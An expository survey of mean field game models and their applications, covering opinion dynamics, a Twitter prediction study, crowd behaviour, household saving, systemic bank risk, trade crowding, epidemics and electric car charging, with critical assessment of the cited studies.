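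Another example models paradigm shifts in science. If a share θ of researchers works on a paradigm, the productivity of each of them is

[aθʳ + (1 − a)(1 − θ)ʳ]^(1/r),

where a measures how little the paradigm depends on work in the rival one. Gomes and colleagues set r = ¾, with a = 0.5 for the old paradigm and 0.9 for the new one. Under this formula, productivity is 0.40 if everyone works on the old paradigm and 0.87 if everyone works on the new one. But a researcher who switches to the new paradigm alone has a productivity of only 0.05. A community can therefore remain with the less productive paradigm even though its members look ahead.

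In the third example from Gomes and colleagues, consumers choose between two products. The simulation shows a jump at about 65%, which they interpret as the share that the first product needs to remain competitive. However, their formula makes a product more expensive when more people buy it. Consumers then prefer the less popular product, so Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition holds. There should therefore be no jump, and the threshold does not seem to follow from the model.

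*Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2019) calls the consumer model a toy example for demonstrating numerical methods and studies a version in which people switch only if the gain exceeds a threshold. Gomes and colleagues chose all their parameters for illustration and did not use data.

### Voters who expect the past to return

Festa and colleagues also simulated their forward-forward model, in which people expect the population to retrace its past, and compared it with an ordinary mean field game. Opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. Campaigns advertise the positions 0.2 and 0.8, and the one at 0.2 is three times as strong. People also want to be close to the average opinion of those who think roughly as they do.

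With a correct forecast, people see that 0.2 will win. No camps form, and the mean moves steadily toward 0.2. Without the forecast, the population splits into two camps. The right camp at first attracts people from the left one, and by about time 10 only one camp remains. It then drifts slowly to 0.2. Dropping the forecast changes the path but not the final outcome in this case. If people discount the future heavily, opinions quickly settle around the advertised positions.

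Camps can also last, with half the population gathered around each position, when the penalty for changing one's mind is four times as large and both campaigns are equally strong. Festa and colleagues then made the campaign for 0.8 stronger for the first 5% of the time and the campaign for 0.2 stronger for the rest. In the long run 0.8 wins, although the average opinion is still on the 0.2 side when the 0.8 campaign loses its advantage. They conclude that advertising matters most while the camps are forming. This may depend on their choice not to discount the future, which lets people go on expecting the early campaign to return.

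A version with two political dimensions has voters spread over a square and candidates near opposite corners. If the campaigns are equally strong, neither side wins. A weak third candidate on one side draws voters into a central group, which eventually moves to the main candidate on that side. A candidate can also win by first advertising a moderate position and then moving outward in steps, taking the voters along.

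In these simulations, the candidate on the same side as the average opinion wins, even if most voters are on the other side. For example, if two voters are at 0.2 and one is at −0.8, the average is negative, so the candidate on the negative side wins with one voter out of three. Festa and colleagues did not compare the simulations with real elections. Nobody has proved that forward-forward models settle down in the long run.

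### Groups and networks

*An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (Laurière, 2025) describes ways to relax the standard assumption that players are interchangeable, including games with multiple populations, networks or dominant players.

In a multi-population game, people are interchangeable only within their own group. Each group has its own value function and distribution, so a game with K groups has K pairs of equations. The equations must be solved together because people's costs can depend on all K distributions.

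Division into groups can keep opinions apart even when everyone wants to conform. In the conformity model with pressure w = 3, stubbornness k = 1 and two groups of equal size, the gap between the groups' mean opinions eventually shrinks to 25% of its initial size if people give both groups equal weight. If they put 90% of the weight on their own group, the gap shrinks only to 62.5%. Differences within each group shrink to 25% in both cases.

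On a network, two people may have entirely different neighbours, so even dividing the population into a few groups may not be enough. A graphon describes a very large network by a function W(x, y), the density of links between people with labels x and y. In a graphon game, a person with label x responds to the average over all labels y, weighted by W(x, y). Each label has its own value function and distribution. The game is the standard mean field game if W is constant, and a multi-population game if W takes one value within groups and another between them. The 90% example corresponds to links that are nine times as dense within groups as between them.

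This limit suits networks in which each person is linked to a substantial share of the population. If everyone has ten friends, however large the population, the average opinion of those friends remains random, and a single friend can still noticeably change it.

People may also be linked in several ways at once. *Adversarial Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games over Multigraphs* (2021) combines word of mouth between neighbours with social media that connect everybody, and adds an adversary, such as a media company that tries to manipulate opinion. The paper notes that global links can produce consensus, while local links alone may produce only clusters. It proves that the combined game has a unique equilibrium when motion is linear and costs are quadratic.

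### A test on Twitter

In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017) report the first test of a mean field game model on a real social media population. They followed 406 Twitter users in Atlanta for 27 days and recorded, for each hour from 9 a.m. to midnight, what share of them posted on each of 15 topics. The data do not include the users' opinions on those topics.

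Yang and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the reward from 21 days of data instead of assuming one. The estimated reward was highest when people moved toward topics that were already popular. They then predicted each of the other six days from its initial distribution. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual distributions are identical.

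| Method | Error at the end of the day | Average error over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean field game | 0.0029 | 0.0049 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.0070 | 0.0081 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The mean field model's end-of-day error was 58% smaller than that of vector autoregression, a standard statistical method that predicts the shares from their past values. But part of this success comes from the form of the model, whose rule for switching topics has a single adjustable number that sets how strongly people favour popular topics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this design introduced bias, and suggest that the small dataset may explain the neural network's poor result.

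The test doesn't show that the users were playing a game either. To estimate the reward, Yang and colleagues treat the whole population as one decision-maker who maximises the total reward. They present a theorem that this is equivalent to the game, but the proof leaves out how a change in the distribution affects the later value of being in each state. As the example of the two roads showed, a planner and self-interested players usually choose differently. The good predictions therefore support a model of the population as a whole more than the claim that individuals were in equilibrium.

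### Generative adversarial networks

Banez, Gao and co-authors have applied multi-population mean field games to opinions in social networks. In later work, they connected such games to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

*Connecting GANs, MFGs, and OT* (2020) describes one connection between generative adversarial networks (GANs) and mean field games. Training a GAN on a finite dataset corresponds to a cooperative game with N players, and training on unlimited data corresponds to the limit of that game as N grows. Because the players cooperate, the limit is a mean field control problem rather than a Nash equilibrium.

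Adversarial training can also help to solve the equations of a given game. *Generative Adversarial Network* (2021) trains two networks to satisfy the HJB and Kolmogorov equations. On a test problem, this took 200,000 iterations, compared with a million for a similar method without adversarial training. The test concerned numerical accuracy and used no data on opinions.

### Forecasting public sentiment

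In *Forecasting Public Sentiments via Mean Field Games*, Klibanov, McGoff and Truong (2025) want to predict public attitudes, for example to health measures. They represent a sentiment as a number between −1 and 1. Solving a mean field game normally requires the cost or reward at the final time, which a forecaster doesn't know. They instead assume that the distribution m and the value function u are both known today, and solve the equations for m and u forward in time.

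The HJB equation is unstable in this direction. Its diffusion term alone would amplify a small error of the form cos(2πx) about fiftyfold in 0.1 units of time. Klibanov and colleagues therefore search for smooth functions u and m that come as close as possible to satisfying both equations, with more weight on early times. They prove that there is a single best solution within a bounded set, and that a standard iterative method converges to it without a good first guess. If the error in the initial data is δ, the error in the forecast is at most of order √δ, except near the end of the period.

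Klibanov and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. In the tests with a known solution, they chose u, computed the matching m and added an extra term so that both equations held. They then added 3% noise to the initial data. The forecasts were accurate up to time 1 and deteriorated after that, but the paper shows the errors only as plots. In the other tests, including one meant to resemble real sentiment, the true solution was unknown, so they could check only how closely their answer satisfied the equations. The fit was poor before time 0.3.

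These tests also leave out most of the interaction between people that makes the model a game. Other people's influence enters through an integral of m with constant weights, which is just the total population and never changes. In the tests without the extra term, nobody's reward therefore depends on what others think. A forecast for a real population would also need today's value function, the total future reward that people with each sentiment expect, which opinion polls don't measure. Klibanov and colleagues suggest estimating it from past observations or trying several possibilities, and leave applications to real data for later work.

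## Applications in crowds, economics, finance and engineering

The Twitter study had to infer people's goals from their behavior. Models of physical crowds are easier to test, because researchers can film how people move, and people's goals are usually clear. Most other applications, from household saving to power grids, have had no comparable test.

### Mexican waves

In a Mexican wave, spectators in a stadium stand up and sit down in turn. Guéant, Lasry and Lions modelled it in their 2011 lecture notes. The seats form a ring, and each spectator controls their posture z, from 0 for sitting to 1 for standing. In a simple case, a spectator incurs a penalty of ½α² for changing posture at speed α, and another of Kz(1 − z) for the discomfort of being between sitting and standing. Spectators also want to match their two neighbours, so each neighbour adds a penalty of c/2 times the squared difference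 in posture per unit of distance.

If the seats are close together, the best responses of spectators who are between sitting and standing satisfy

∂ₜₜz + c ∂ₓₓz = K(1 − 2z).

A wave that travels at speed v solves this equation:

z = ½(1 − cos(2π(x − vt)/w)), with width w = 2π√((v² + c)/(2K)).

Everyone outside this stretch stays seated. Such an equilibrium exists for every speed at which the wave fits into the stadium, and faster waves are wider. Everyone staying seated is also an equilibrium, and spectators are better off in it. The model explains how imitation can keep a wave going, but not how the wave starts or how fast it travels.

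### Pedestrians who step aside

In a controlled experiment, a cylinder moved through a dense standing crowd. People stepped sideways to let it pass and then returned, leaving gaps in front of and behind the cylinder and crowding at its sides. *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players* (Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues, 2022) compares several models with this result. When simulated people respond mainly to physical contact, the cylinder pushes them forward and they pile up ahead of it. When they avoid only the next collision, they mostly walk away from the cylinder.

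In the mean field game, a pedestrian's state is their position and their control is their velocity. Their objective penalizes effort and the density of the crowd around them, with an extremely large penalty for being inside the cylinder.

Foresight can change whether a pedestrian steps out of the cylinder's way. Suppose that walking at speed α takes effort ½α² per second, and that the cylinder follows a pedestrian at 0.5 metres per second for ten seconds. Walking ahead of it takes a total effort of 1.25. Stepping half a metre aside in one second and back in another takes 0.25, so it is better unless the penalty for extra crowding exceeds 1. But a pedestrian who considers only the next second walks ahead, because the effort in that second is 0.125 either way and stepping aside adds a crowding penalty.

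The mean field game reproduces the sideways steps when fast movement is heavily penalized. Bonnemain and colleagues describe the match as semi-quantitative. They chose two parameters to fit the experiment and acknowledge that other collision-avoidance models might do better than the one they tried. They also simulated people boarding a crowded metro. Some of the simulated passengers stayed on the platform, as real ones did in a photograph from Lyon, although the model had no special rule for this.

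Later work used versions of the experiment in which people had less information. *Mean-Field Games Modeling of Anticipation in Dense Crowds* (2024) compares participants who faced the cylinder with others who turned their backs and deliberately did not anticipate it. A discount factor represents the second group's shorter foresight. *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information* (2023) acknowledges that pedestrians "clearly cannot compute" the equilibrium, so the model's good fit is better evidence that they look ahead than that they optimise exactly.

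### Households that save for bad times

Economists' models of saving against uncertain income, developed by Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and Rao Aiyagari, predate mean field games. Achdou, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics*, rewrote them in continuous time. A household has wealth a and an income that jumps at random between a low level y₁ and a high level y₂. It chooses its consumption c, and its wealth changes at the rate yⱼ + ra − c, where r is the interest rate. If h(c) is the utility of consumption and ρ the discount rate, the HJB equation in a stationary equilibrium is

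ρuⱼ = max over c of [h(c) + (yⱼ + ra − c) ∂ₐuⱼ] + λⱼ(uₖ − uⱼ).

Here k is the other income level, and λⱼ is the rate at which the household switches to it. The household can borrow only up to a limit. Other households affect this one only through the interest rate, which must make total saving equal to the supply of bonds.

Achdou and colleagues showed that households with low incomes reach the borrowing limit in a finite time if they stay unlucky. Some share of the population is therefore exactly at the limit. The solution is simple in the special case where income is certain, savings earn no interest, borrowing is impossible and utility is exponential. An impatient household with savings a then spends √(2νa) more than its income, where ν increases with impatience. The table uses ν = $500 per month per month.

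| Savings | Spending above income | Months until savings run out | Share of a small windfall spent within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $2,000 a month | 4 | 25% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 a month | 2 | 50% |
| $250 | $500 a month | 1 | 100% |

The effect of a government payment on spending therefore depends on how many households are close to the limit, which a model with one average household cannot show.

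The rewriting also made these models faster to solve. On a grid, the matrix for the Kolmogorov equation is the transpose of the one for the HJB equation, so solving the first takes almost no extra work once the second is solved. With 1,000 wealth levels, Achdou and colleagues computed a stationary equilibrium in about a quarter of a second on a laptop. In a test with a fixed interest rate, their method computed total consumption 10 to 500 times faster than a leading discrete-time method of equal accuracy. The method can also handle large indivisible purchases such as houses, which may trap some households in poverty.

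This method does not cover common noise, such as the economy-wide shocks that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith added to these models in 1998. Later researchers extended the method to such shocks. Achdou and colleagues say the basic model is too simple to be a realistic theory of income and wealth. Economists have compared spending from windfalls in richer versions of the model with household data.

### Banks that fail together

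Carmona and colleagues designed the lending game in the first section to study systemic risk, the danger that many banks fail at once. A bank defaults if the logarithm of its reserves falls to a level D. If D is −0.7, the logarithm starts at 0, and the noise has strength 1, a bank on its own defaults within one unit of time with probability 48%. In simulations with ten banks and fast lending, usually none defaults.

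But lending moves reserves between banks without changing their average. If the average falls to D and lending is fast, almost all the banks fall with it. The probability of this depends on the number of banks and on how much of their noise is common.

| Number of banks | Independent noises | One quarter of the variance is common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 100 | 3 in a trillion | 17% |
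| limit | 0 | 16% |

In equilibrium, the banks act as if they were lending to one another at a faster rate. This makes individual defaults rarer but leaves every number in the table unchanged. The assumption about common shocks therefore matters far more for systemic risk than the banks' strategies do. Carmona calls the model a toy and notes that a realistic version would have to treat too-big-to-fail banks differently.

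### Trading with and against the crowd

In the standard-model section, investors hurried to sell their shares because the others' sales would lower the price. *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding* (Cardaliaguet and Lehalle, 2016) also covers investors whose positions differ from the crowd's. An investor's state is the number of shares q still to sell, which is negative for a buyer, and the control is the trading speed.

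In the earlier example, the average inventory E falls at a rate of 2. If the deadline is far away and the penalty for unsold shares is suitable, an investor with q shares to sell does so at the rate q + E. An investor with one share therefore sells at rate 2 when the others also have one share each on average, and at rate 1 when buyers and sellers balance. If the others need to buy one share each, this investor waits, because their purchases will raise the price.

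An investor with no shares also sells, by borrowing them. When E starts at 1, this investor sells at rate 1, owes a quarter of a share after 0.7 units of time, and then buys back at a lower price.

Cardaliaguet and Lehalle also respond to the objection that people can't calculate an equilibrium. In their model, investors play the same game every day without knowing that it is a game. Each estimates the market's net trading from past days, with some error, and trades optimally given that estimate. If trades have a small enough effect on prices, the estimates end up close to the equilibrium, within a constant times the measurement error. The assumption that investors can estimate net trading is plausible, since investment banks send their clients regular reports on such flows, but the numerical examples use illustrative parameters.

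*Strategic Index Reconstitution* applies similar ideas to changes in a stock index. Index funds have to buy the shares that join the index, so other traders try to buy them first. These traders hold different beliefs about which shares will join, adjust their positions after the announcement, and sell to the funds when the change takes effect.

If the average belief of n traders equals the average in the infinite population, their equilibrium trading rates differ from the mean field rates by order 1/n, and a trader can gain at most order 1/n² by abandoning the mean field rates. If the beliefs are a random sample, their average typically differs from the population average by order n^(−1/2). The bound on the error in the trading rates then becomes order n^(−1/2), and the bound on the gain becomes order 1/n.

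In simulations with five shares, adding traders reduces price swings around the change. The traders also sell more shares than they own and buy them back later, which fits data on short selling. The paper also cites data showing that new members of the S&P 500 beat the index by 4.94% around the announcement in the 1990s, but by only 1.02% in the 2010s. Their excess return over the 100 trading days before the announcement rose from 9.60% to 18.68%, perhaps because more traders now buy early. But companies often join an index because their shares have already risen, which could also explain the increase. The simulations reproduce the direction of some of these effects, but the paper does not fit the model to the data.

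### Choosing contacts during an epidemic

In an epidemic game, a person's state is susceptible, infected or recovered, and the control is how many contacts they have. For example, let 1 be the normal number of contacts and let reducing it to c cost ½(1 − c)² per day. If a share I of the population is infected, a susceptible person catches the disease at a daily rate of βcI. The best choice is

c = 1 − βI·Δ,

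where Δ is the extra future cost of being infected rather than susceptible. With β = 0.3, Δ = 20 and 5% of people infected, each susceptible person reduces their contacts by 30%. The future matters through Δ. People who expect to catch the disease later anyway have less reason to avoid it now, while those who expect a vaccine soon have more.

*Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (2025) describes the equilibrium of an epidemic mean field game with seven ordinary differential equations. Four run forward in time for the shares of susceptible, infected, recovered and dead people, and three run backward for individuals' value functions. Infected people who care only about themselves don't reduce their contacts, because they already have the disease, whereas a planner would take into account the people they infect.

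Vaccination has a similar problem. Suppose an epidemic cannot spread once 75% of people are immune. At that level an unvaccinated person faces almost no risk, so even a small cost or side effect would make them refuse the vaccine. As *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (2026) recounts, earlier work found that rational individuals vaccinate less than would be best for society.

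In *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks*, Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo (2025) let people's risk depend on how many others they normally meet. They also used a real network of social contacts, and both choices make the inputs more realistic. Testing the game itself would also require data on how people changed their contacts as infections rose and fell.

### Charging electric cars

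Engineers can program the players, as in the mobile phone problem of Huang, Caines and Malhamé, so they can use a mean field equilibrium to design the players' behavior instead of predicting it. Electric cars that charge overnight are a simple example. A car's state is the energy it still needs, its control is the charging rate, and the other cars affect it because their total demand raises the price of electricity.

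Suppose that other uses of electricity require 9, 7, 6 and 8 gigawatts in four successive hours, and that electric cars need 6 gigawatt-hours in total. In equilibrium, the cars use 0, 2, 3 and 1 gigawatts in those hours. Total demand is then 9 gigawatts in every hour, so no car can save money by charging at a different time. If the price equals the marginal cost of generation, this is also the cheapest schedule for the whole system. If all the cars charged in the first hour, demand would reach 15 gigawatts.

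The cars could miss this equilibrium if they all responded to the latest forecast. They would first choose the third hour, making it the most expensive, then switch to the second, then back to the third, and so on forever. With fictitious play, the average after six rounds is exactly the equilibrium.

### Solving larger games

A grid works well when a player has one or two state variables, but it quickly becomes too large with more. Achdou and colleagues mention sparse grids, which leave out most of the points, as a way to handle four or more variables.

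Laurière describes several alternatives to repeated best responses. Online mirror descent keeps a running total of how well each action has done and gives the better ones higher probability. Another method rewards players for randomizing their actions somewhat, so that a small change in the forecast does not make everyone switch at once. Both can replace fictitious play on a grid.

Neural networks can replace the grid. One network represents the value function and is trained until it nearly satisfies the HJB equation at randomly chosen states. A large sample of simulated players can represent the population. In reinforcement learning, a simulated player instead improves its strategy by trial and error, and may not need the equations of motion. The new strategy then determines a new population, to which the player has to adapt.

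Cohen, Hebner and colleagues combine these ideas in a method that solved single-controller problems with up to 200 state variables. One network estimates the value function and another chooses the control. In a mean field game, this would handle the HJB step for a fixed forecast of the population. The forecast would still have to converge, and a more accurate network does not prevent oscillation like that in the charging example.
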